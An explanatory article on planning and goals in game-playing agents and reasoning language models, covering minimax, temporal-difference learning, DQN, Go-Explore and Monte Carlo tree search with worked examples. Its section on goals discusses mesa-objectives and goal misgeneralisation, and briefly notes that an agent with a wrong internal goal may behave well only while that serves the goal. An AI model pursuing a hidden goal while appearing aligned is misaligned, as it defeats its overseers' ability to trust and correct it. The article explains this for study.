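# Goal-directed planning in game-playing AI agents and in reasoning language models

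## Planning, search and goals: what the words mean

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out what would follow from it and from its alternatives. Game-playing programs were the first AI systems that people could watch doing this. A chess program tries out moves on an internal copy of the board, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects. Other game programs learned by trial and error to pick good moves without looking ahead. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined the two approaches by using learned networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures through repeated trial runs.

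More recently, researchers have turned to reasoning language models, which write out a chain of thought (intermediate steps, mostly in ordinary words) before they answer. When the task is a board game, those steps often read like lookahead ("if white goes here, black goes there"). Researchers disagree about whether the steps function as lookahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two camps and argue that both have relied mainly on results and looked too little at the structure of the reasoning. One camp holds that a system that writes text strictly from left to right can't support the search and backtracking that planning needs. The other cites how well these models do at competitive programming, mathematics and strategy games.

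That argument uses a few terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

### The parts of a game

Four-in-a-row, the game Chen and colleagues used, is small enough to illustrate all the definitions. White and black take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a grid with four rows and nine columns. The first player to get four pieces in an unbroken line, in any direction, wins. If the board fills first, the game is a draw.

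A **state** is the situation at a given moment, which here means where the pieces are and whose turn it is. An **action** is a legal move, and there are 36 on the empty board. The **reward** is the number that training pushes the system to increase. The natural choice is +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else. Adding a small reward for getting three in a row might lead a learner to collect threes while losing games.

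The **return** is the total reward from the present moment to the end, usually with a discount on rewards that arrive later:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a win on the current move is worth 1 and a win two steps later is worth 0.81. If it is 1, the return in four-in-a-row is the result of the game.

A **policy** is the rule, or the network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A **value function** estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. Formally, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return for a player who starts there and follows that policy:

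$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and a player wins 60 games out of 100 from some position and loses the other 40, a fair estimate of the position's value is 0.2. The same position may be worth much less to a beginner, because value depends on how the player plays from there. Value can also differ greatly from immediate reward. A white move that creates two separate threats to complete a line earns no immediate reward, but its value is close to 1 unless black can win at once, because black can block only one of the threats.

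The last term is a **model of the environment**, which is anything that predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. In a board game, the rules determine what the board looks like after white's move but not black's reply, so white also needs an assumption about how black will play. Researchers call a system model-based if it plans with a model, and model-free if it learns its policy or values directly from experience. In a video game or a kitchen, the system isn't given the rules, so it has to learn any model it uses. Such a learned simulator is often called a world model.

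### Search trees and minimax

Looking ahead produces a tree. The current position is the root, each possible move is a branch, and each reply is a further branch from that move. One move by one player is a **ply**. The **depth** of a search is how many plies ahead it looks, and its **breadth** is how many alternatives it considers at each step.

Search trees grow quickly with depth. An empty four-in-a-row board allows 36 first moves, 1,260 ways to play the first two plies and more than 1.4 million ways to play the first four. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves and a typical Go position about 250, so a program can rarely follow every line to the end of the game. It usually has to stop early and score unfinished positions, using either a learned value function or a hand-written formula called a heuristic. The heuristic Chen and colleagues used for four-in-a-row adds points for pieces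 near the centre and for two or three in a row that the opponent hasn't blocked, then scores the opponent's pieces the same way and subtracts the result.

Suppose white is choosing between moves A and B, and black has two sensible replies to each. Higher scores are better for white.

| White's move | Score right after the move | Score after black's one reply | Score after black's other reply | Worst case for white |
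|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Black wants white to do badly, so black will answer A with the reply that leaves white on 3, and B with the reply that leaves white on 5. White should therefore play B. This is **minimax**: assume that the opponent picks the minimum, then take the maximum of those minimums. In a deeper tree the same rule works upward from the bottom, one ply at a time, a process called backup:

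$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the search stops at } s \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if white is to move at } s \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if black is to move at } s \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the heuristic score and $s'$ runs over the positions one move further on.

The answer depends on how we assume black will play. If black replies at random, A is the better move, because the scores after A average 6 and those after B average 5.5. The answer also depends on the heuristic scores at the bottom of the tree, since minimax guarantees white at least 5 only if the heuristic was right about the position it scored 5.

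A player who chooses by scoring only the position right after each candidate move sees 7 for A and 4 for B, and picks A. Chen and colleagues call such a player **myopic**. A myopic player may still examine black's replies, or even write them all down, but its choice depends only on the 7 and the 4, not on the rest of the tree.

Other players fall between these two. Chen and colleagues describe one that mixes the immediate score with the backed-up score, giving the backed-up score a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A then scores $7 - 4w$ and B scores $4 + w$, so the player switches from A to B once $w$ passes 0.6. Given enough of a player's moves, and the tree the player considered before each one, a researcher can estimate how much the lookahead influenced the player's choices by finding the weight that best predicts the moves.

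### Planning on the spot and planning in advance

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, distinguishes two kinds of planning by when the agent uses its model. In **decision-time planning**, the agent uses the model to act better while it is interacting with the environment, as when white runs the minimax calculation at every turn for the position on the board. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game, is one of the thesis's examples. In **background planning**, the agent uses the model to improve itself when it isn't interacting with the environment, as when white practises over many simulated games until it can find good moves without calculation.

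Decision-time planning puts all its effort into the position that has come up, but it takes time at every move. Background planning is done in advance, so the player can answer at once, but some of the work goes into positions that never arise, and the player has to generalise to the ones that do. Neither is always better. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on tasks that call for fast responses. In their classical versions, background planning did better. In their modern versions, decision-time planning did as well or better, both when the agent had to learn its model along the way and when it had to transfer what it had learned to another task.

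Researchers also call planning prepared in advance amortised, because most of the computation happens during training. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a Google DeepMind case study on chess, points out that the strongest chess engines combine it with search, which uses a network's quick scores. Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, had a network trained on the value estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on heuristics from human chess players. The new network's weights therefore in effect encoded some of the earlier program's way of evaluating positions.

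A player acting from a stored policy isn't planning when it moves, however much planning went into its training. But training might also produce a network that looks ahead internally, and its behavior can be hard to tell from that of a network that has only learned good reactions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) offer a workable test, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent doesn't need a separate, explicit model. The paper reports that a model-free agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, met all three conditions.

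### How a language model produces text

A language model takes some text and gives a probability for each possible next **token**, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" lower probabilities. To generate text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

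Large language models are neural networks with under a billion to many trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Pretraining also gives them much of their ability to answer questions, since an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Further training on questions and instructions strengthens this ability.

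The vocabulary of games applies fairly well to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the network is the policy. Chen and colleagues had a model play four-in-a-row by giving it the rules and the board as text, and it returned a row and a column.

The basic loop doesn't compare alternatives. The software draws a token and moves on, without going back to try another branch. So if a language model plans, there seem to be two places where it could happen. It could happen inside the network, in the computation behind a single token, or across the tokens of a chain of thought, where the model can write out one line of play and draw on it when writing the next. Text can look like planning without either happening, as the myopic player shows.

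### Three senses of "goal"

"Goal" is the most ambiguous of these words. Reinforcement learning textbooks define an agent's goal as maximising its reward. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this conflates what training optimises a system to do with what the system itself optimises for, if anything.

The **base objective** is the criterion used to train a system. In reinforcement learning, it comes from the reward the designer sets, such as +1 for winning a game of four-in-a-row. It shapes the system during training, but the system's moves don't depend on it afterward.

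A **mesa-objective** (from the Greek for "below") is an objective that a system represents internally and uses to search for plans or outputs that score well. Many systems have none. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself runs no search. Similarly, a network could in principle play four-in-a-row well using only learned responses to positions, without searching.

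The **behavioural objective** is the outcome that a system appears to aim at, as an ideal observer would infer it from the system's actions. In a trivial sense everything has one, even a bottle cap or a brick. The term becomes informative when the system keeps steering towards the same outcome in situations that are new to it.

Hubinger and colleagues show how the goal an agent learns can differ from the goal it was rewarded for. They imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. In training, every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward, and training can't favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may head for the red objects as skilfully as before. Researchers now call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The same ambiguity could arise in a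 four-in-a-row program whose training wins were all horizontal.

An experimenter can test the red-door agent's goal by repainting the doors and watching what it does. The goals of real systems are harder to identify. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent that keeps missing a target may have the goal but lack the skill, and an agent with the wrong internal goal may behave well for as long as that serves its goal.

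Their own experiment illustrates the difficulty. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through small grid mazes presented as text. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The model might have a weak, separate goal of collecting keys, or just a habit picked up from text in which keys usually matter, and its moves don't show which.

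Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the target were, along with some of the upcoming moves, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence of goal pursuit than the moves alone, but it doesn't identify an objective, because a system can represent where something is without that being the reason it goes there.

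### Four questions

Four questions are worth asking of any system that seems to plan.

1. **What does it look ahead with?** It might use the exact rules of a game, a learned model, or its own written text. Some strong players use nothing at all at the moment of choice.
2. **What scores the outcomes?** Candidates include a hand-written heuristic, a learned value function and the final result of a trial game. A deep search with a poor scorer can still choose badly.
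3. **Does the lookahead decide the choice?** The most direct test is to remove or alter the lookahead and see whether the action changes.
4. **Where does its goal come from?** A programmer may have written it into the code, or a user may have stated it in a prompt. If it came out of training, the goal the system pursues may differ from the one its designers had in mind.

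## Early game programs: looking ahead and learning by trial and error, 1959–2016

Lookahead and learning by trial and error developed as separate traditions in the second half of the twentieth century. One of the earliest learning programs, a checkers player that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s, used both.

### Samuel's checkers player

Samuel's (1959) checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, chose its moves by minimax. It had about 30 seconds per move on an IBM 704, so it normally searched only three plies ahead. If a capture was pending, it looked further, up to 20 plies, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading.

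The score was a weighted sum of measurements, such as how freely each side could move. The most important measurement was piece advantage, and Samuel did not let the learning procedure change it. He pointed out that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. He therefore treated that sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. Learning changed only how the program evaluated positions.

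Samuel found that the program also needed what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every position is winning, so the search has no grounds for choosing the move that makes progress. Samuel reduced the magnitude of each score slightly for every ply it was passed up the tree. The program then chose near wins over distant ones and, when losing, chose moves that delayed the loss. The discount factor $\gamma$ has the same effect in reinforcement learning.

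The simpler of Samuel's two learning methods was memorisation. The program saved positions it had met, with their backed-up scores. If a later three-ply search ended at a saved position, the saved score already reflected three more plies, so the program was effectively looking six plies ahead. After saving about 53,000 positions, it opened well and recognised many won and lost endings. Its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions there.

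The other method adjusted the weights in the scoring formula. Samuel ran two players, Alpha and Beta, against each other. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. It was hard to tell whether a score was wrong, because there was no expert to ask and the end of the game was many moves away. Samuel compared the score Alpha had given a position with the score it got one move later by looking ahead from the new position. Lookahead makes a crude formula more accurate, so he treated the later score as the more accurate one. If the later score minus the earlier one, which he called delta, was positive, the terms that had raised the earlier score deserved more weight.

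Samuel noted that a program could make its successive scores agree perfectly by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed piece-advantage term prevented this by tying the scores to something that mattered in the game.

Samuel also ran into the problem of **credit assignment**, or working out which of many steps caused a success or failure. His first version ignored small deltas, so it credited the positions just before a spectacular capture but not the quieter moves that had prepared it. To correct this, he let delta build up over several moves before acting on it, though he admitted that this could push the credit too far back.

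After 28 of these training games, the program was described as "a better-than-average player". It still couldn't win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner. In a 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel made it look much further ahead with **alpha-beta pruning**, which skips branches that can't affect the choice. In the four-in-a-row example from the previous section, move B guarantees white a score of 5. Once white finds a reply to A that leaves it with 3, it can drop A without examining the other reply. Checkers masters still beat the improved program.

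### Deep Blue

Chess programmers put most of their effort into lookahead. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. According to its designers (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*), the machine had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, with a peak of 330 million. In three minutes it could follow every line of play about 12 plies deep.

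It followed some lines much further. The designers knew that strong human players calculate beyond any depth a uniform search could reach, so they extended the search where one side's moves left the other only one good reply. These extensions reduced the depth of the uniform search by about two plies.

Speed was only part of the reason for Deep Blue's success. An earlier version lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team then decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next year on the evaluation function, the formula that scored positions. They raised the number of features it could recognise from about 6,400 to about 8,000. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so it is impossible to tell from the rematch which change mattered more.

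Deep Blue's features were detailed. For example, a rook is usually worth less when one of its own pawns blocks its file, but if that pawn can capture an enemy pawn, the file may soon open. Deep Blue therefore gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues thought this rule was critical in the second game of the match. They created and tuned the large majority of such features by hand, with a grandmaster's advice. Using an automated tool, however, they found that their weights for pawns sheltering the king were too low, and raised them.

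Deep Blue looked ahead using the exact rules of chess, and this search clearly determined its moves. People supplied its method for evaluating unfinished positions, which would not have helped it play another game.

### TD-Gammon and temporal-difference learning

Backgammon is poorly suited to deep search because each of the 21 possible dice rolls allows about 20 legal moves, so the tree grows by a factor of several hundred at every ply. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a program that put its computing power into training. TD-Gammon was a neural network that took in a position and estimated the chances of each outcome. It learned by self-play, a method that researchers have recently tried with language models too. Starting from random weights, the network chose the moves for both sides and learned only from the results of the games.

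Those results arrive only after dozens of moves. **Temporal-difference learning** deals with the delay by correcting each estimate towards the one that follows it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state, $r$ is the reward received between them, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the difference between the program's estimate at $s$ and its estimate one step later, including the reward $r$.

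Suppose a win is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The program values a position at 0.2, moves, and reaches one it values at 0.5. There is no reward yet, so the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the value of the first position rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.23. The program then wins from the second position. The game is over, so there is no next value to add and the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The value of the second position rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. If a later game passes through the same two positions, the value of the first rises to 0.23 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.23) = 0.262. The win has now raised the value of a position two steps before it, and with more games it will affect earlier positions as well.

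This is a backup, like the one in minimax, but it uses only the continuation that occurred in play, so the program never has to examine the alternatives. Tesauro's version, called TD(λ), also sent part of each error back to earlier positions. If λ is 0.7, the position one step earlier gets 70% of the correction and the one before that gets 49%. The method closely resembles Samuel's delta, except that Samuel got his later, better estimate from a search.

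Tesauro first gave the network nothing except the number of checkers at each point on the board. After 200,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program of his that had learned from recorded expert games. He then added the hand-made features Neurogammon had used, and the result played far better than any previous backgammon program. Later versions also had a two-ply search. Their results against leading human players were:

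| Version | Search beyond its own move | Games | Net result in points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Two-ply | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Two-ply | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

The improvement can't all be credited to search, because version 2.0 had also trained for much longer than 1.0, and luck strongly affects results over a few dozen games of backgammon. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to remove many of the remaining errors in technical endgames. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), he reported that the program's positional judgement rivalled that of human experts without lookahead, and that a shallow lookahead made it stronger.

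Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked backgammon players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games. He thought its judgement in vague, complicated positions was far better than his own, but that a human could still do better in simpler positions by calculating. Chess computers had the opposite strengths. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. Experts had played a risky move called slotting on some opening rolls for 30 years, but it almost vanished from tournaments after TD-Gammon rated a different move higher.

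### DQN: one network for many video games

In 2013, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind applied a similar idea to video games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), they trained a network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), on the pixels of the screen and the changes in score. They used the same design and training settings for every game but trained a separate network for each one.

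TD-Gammon could score the position after each legal move because it had the rules of backgammon. DQN had no rules, so it learned a value for each action directly. $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing well afterwards. For each experience, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Suppose the agent moves left and scores a point, and the network values the best action on the next screen at 4. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. If the network had valued moving left at 4.5, training moves that estimate up toward the target. Because the formula uses the maximum, the network learns the value of good play even while the agent plays partly at random, which it must do to discover anything. DQN chose every action at random at the start of training, and Mnih and colleagues reduced the random share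 to one action in ten over the first million frames.

Training a neural network this way had often been unstable. Successive frames of a video game are nearly identical, and the agent's own behaviour determines what data it sees. If the network comes to favour moving left, most of its new examples will come from the left of the screen, which can make a bad habit persist. DQN addressed this with **experience replay**, in which the agent stored its latest million frames and trained on random samples of them. This broke up the runs of similar frames, averaged the training data over many past ways of playing, and let the network use each experience several times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN performed much worse without replay.

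DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. It averaged 168 points to the expert's 31 on Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a bouncing ball, but 1,705 to the expert's 28,010 on Seaquest, a submarine game. Mnih and colleagues wrote that DQN did poorly on games like Seaquest because they require a strategy that extends over a long time. In 2015 the team published results for 49 games in *Nature*. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29.

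When DQN plays, it doesn't look ahead. The network processes the last few frames once and outputs a value for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. No step in this procedure predicts the next screen, so by the definition used here, DQN isn't planning unless the network has learned to do so internally.

The agent's play still looks purposeful because, after training, an action's predicted value reflects its later consequences. In a short stretch of Seaquest that Mnih and colleagues examined, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. An agent that chooses actions by these values will line up shots from many different starting positions, and an observer could fairly say that it is trying to sink submarines. That is a behavioural objective, and it doesn't show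 that the network represents sinking submarines as an aim.

If the rules changed so that sinking submarines cost points, a search program with the new rule in its code would choose differently at its next move, while DQN would keep shooting until enough new experience had changed its values. During training, Mnih and colleagues also counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so the reward didn't reflect the size of a gain or loss.

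### Montezuma's Revenge and sparse reward

DQN scored essentially nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer moves through rooms full of traps. The player earns no points until the explorer has climbed down ladders, jumped gaps, dodged a moving skull and reached a key. Rewards this rare are called **sparse**. An agent that begins by pressing buttons at random almost never earns the first one. With 18 possible actions, the chance of choosing a particular sequence of ten at random is about one in 3.6 trillion. Many sequences reach the key, but all are much longer than ten actions.

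Practice doesn't help because when every reward is 0 and every estimate is near 0, the temporal-difference error is near 0 too, and the agent learns nothing. Lookahead also fails when it can't find a reward. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, also scores 0 on this game because the space of possible situations is too big for its trial runs to find one.

Adding extra rewards along the way can make an agent do worse. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that earns reward for getting closer to a coffee machine. It may drive into a dead end near the machine and stay there. They call such a reward deceptive.

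One older approach was to shorten the problem. In the 1980s Richard Korf wrote programs that solved puzzles such as Rubik's Cube by storing useful sequences of moves and treating each as a single move. In 1993 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton described "feudal" learning, in which a manager sets subgoals and rewards a worker for reaching them, whether or not the environment has given a reward. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh drew many of these ideas together under the name "options". An option, such as "walk to the ladder", is a policy for a smaller task, with rules for where it can start and when it stops. An agent that learns or plans with options might make five choices instead of hundreds. Something still has to come up with useful subgoals, though, and in much of this work the designers chose them.

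### Rewarding the unfamiliar, and going back to it

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, rewarded the agent for exploring, even before it had scored any points. In an environment with few states, a program can count its visits to each state and add a bonus for states it has rarely seen. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the general formula as $r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$, where $e_t$ is the game's own reward, $i_t$ is the bonus and $\beta$ sets the bonus's weight. Counting fails on Atari games because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count is zero.

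Their solution was a **pseudo-count**. A density model, which is a program that estimates how probable each screen is given the screens seen so far, assigns the current screen a probability $\rho$. After learning from that screen once more, it assigns a slightly higher probability $\rho'$. If the model were simply keeping counts, with $\hat N$ sightings of the screen out of $\hat n$, the two numbers would be

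$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

Seeing a familiar screen again barely changes the model. If $\rho$ rises from 0.5 to 0.505, the pseudo-count is about 50. If $\rho$ nearly doubles, from 0.01 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is about 1. Because the model generalizes across similar screens, a room that looks slightly different on each visit still becomes familiar. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a new screen, 0.05 after one sighting and 0.007 after fifty.

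With this bonus, a DQN agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. One run consistently scored 6,600 points. The bonus changes what the agent is trained to do, because the agent now earns reward for reaching unfamiliar places as well as for scoring points. Researchers have since reused count bonuses in work on language models.

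Ecoffet and colleagues thought that agents were still failing for two reasons. One was detachment, in which an agent loses track of a promising area it once reached. The other was derailment, in which the random actions meant for exploring prevent it from getting back there. Their method, **Go-Explore**, keeps an archive of places and repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a saved state from the archive, favouring promising ones.
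2. Go back to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new kinds of state to the archive, and replace an old entry when the new route to it is better.

To keep the archive manageable, they shrank each screen to a coarse image and grouped screens with the same coarse image into one "cell". The agent returned to a state instantly and exactly by loading a saved copy of the game. Because one mistimed jump ruins a route found this way, they used the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that could cope when the emulator behaved unpredictably.

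The trained policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human. When the cells recorded the room, the player's position and the keys held, the average rose to about 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall, the version without this information scored 6,954, just above the human average of 6,463. No earlier method had scored any points on Pitfall under the same test conditions.

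*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, mentions another 2020 agent that succeeded on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, using a controller that adjusted how it learned. Ecoffet and colleagues objected that this agent's tests were easier because the games ran almost without randomness. Their own main result is also limited because it relies on loading saved games, which amounts to having a perfect model of the environment. A robot in a real kitchen can't reload an earlier state. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to earlier states using a learned policy.

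Go-Explore first searches using the game's exact rules, before the agent has to play, and then trains a policy that reacts without looking ahead. This is a form of background planning, and it draws on both traditions that began with Samuel.

### What people believed on the eve of AlphaGo

In 2015 most researchers would have used lookahead for one kind of game and learned values for another. Chess programs relied on search, with an evaluation function that people had largely written by hand. Learned values had worked best in backgammon and, more recently, in Atari games, where the agents reacted quickly but did badly when success depended on a long chain of steps.

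Tesauro hoped TD-Gammon's success would spread, but early attempts to repeat it in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Mnih and colleagues describe a widespread belief that the method worked only in backgammon. This belief was reasonable because dice help a program that learns by playing itself. They push it into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance two copies of a bad player can keep repeating the same few mistakes. Dice also make the chance of winning change gradually from one position to the next, which makes it easier to learn. Researchers had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network could fail to settle on any answer, and for years most of them used simpler formulas. DQN weakened that objection because its training stayed stable in every game tested.

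Tesauro had already suggested in 1995 that heavy training before play could complement heavy search during play. In the late 1990s, Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver developed TD-Leaf, which applies temporal-difference learning to the position at the end of the best line found by a minimax search. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning* lists KnightCap among the chess programs that used temporal-difference learning to tune their evaluation functions.

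Neither looking ahead nor learning by trial and error seemed to be enough for Go. The game has many more possible moves per turn than chess, and nobody had written a good formula for scoring an unfinished game. The best Go programs of 2015 used Monte Carlo tree search and played like strong amateurs. Many researchers thought a win over a top professional was about ten years away.

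## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: tree search joined to learned networks, 2016–2018

The search methods that had worked in chess failed in Go, partly because Go is a much larger game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives the length of a typical game as about 150 plies, compared with 80 in chess, and each ply offers about seven times as many moves. Looking four plies ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences of moves in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

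The bigger obstacle was scoring unfinished games. In chess, a scoring formula can count pieces, since a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. In Go all stones are alike, the winner is whoever controls more of the board, and good players often let a group of stones die to gain more elsewhere. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* that even at the end of a game, human players have to agree on who owns which area, and play on if they disagree. A scoring formula would have to determine ownership in the middle of a game.

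### Monte Carlo tree search and UCT

A program can score a position without a formula by playing on from it, more or less at random, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. One such trial game, called a **rollout**, is weak evidence, but if white wins 70 rollouts out of 100, the position probably favours white. Rollouts had given superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble but only weak amateur play in Go, where a random player usually misses the one reply that refutes a bad move.

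In 2006 Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, put rollouts inside a growing tree. This is **Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS). The program repeats four stages thousands of times before each move:

1. **Selection.** It starts at the current position and moves down the tree built so far, choosing at each position a move that has done well or that it has rarely tried.
2. **Expansion.** When it runs off the edge of the tree, it adds a new position there.
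3. **Evaluation.** It scores the new position. In 2006 this meant a rollout.
4. **Backup.** It goes back up the path, adding one to the visit count of every move on it and updating each move's average result.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has visited most. A high average may come from two lucky trials, but a move collects hundreds of visits only if it keeps doing well.

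The selection stage needs a rule, and Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, supplied one by borrowing from the study of slot machines. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out better. Their rule, **UCT** (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), treats each position in the tree as such a row and picks the move with the largest

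$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_{\text{move}}}}$$

$Q$ is the move's average result so far, $N_{\text{move}}$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of times the search has passed through the position, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The second term shrinks as a move is tried and slowly grows while the search tries other moves, so no move is ruled out permanently. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the search settles on the best move with enough trials, and they bounded the error after a finite number of trials.

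Averaging works even against an opponent who picks the worst reply for you, because the selection rule also chooses the opponent's moves, using the opponent's results. In the earlier four-in-a-row example, black's two replies to move A left white with 3 or 9, and the replies to B left white with 5 or 6. If the search tried every reply equally often, A would look better, just as it did against an opponent who replies at random. But the selection rule soon sends most trials to the replies that are worst for white. After nine trials of the reply worth 3 and one of the reply worth 9, A's average is 3.6. With the same split, B's average is 5.1, so the search chooses B, as minimax would, without computing a minimum.

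Programmers had reason to distrust Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which deliberately leaves most lines of play almost unexamined. Aske Plaat, who wrote *Learning to Play*, describes how his generation, brought up on minimax, made sure to try every move because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. MCTS still beat minimax easily at Go.

### Adding a learned policy: PUCT

A human player considers only a handful of moves, but UCT gives every untried move the same infinite bonus. A program that follows the formula strictly therefore has to try all 250 moves once before it tries any of them twice, and it has to do the same at each new position further down the tree.

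AlphaGo's search used a variant of a rule called **PUCT** (the P stands for "predictor"), which adds a policy's opinion of each move. At each position it picks the move with the largest

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1 + N_{\text{move}}}$$

$P$ is the **prior**, the probability that the policy gives the move before any search. Suppose the search has tried three moves 16 times in all, with $c$ at 1.5:

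| Move | Average result Q | Prior P | Visits N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 11 | 1.5 × 0.5 × 4 ÷ 12 = 0.25 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 4 ÷ 5 = 0.36 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 × 0.2 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.60 | 0.70 |

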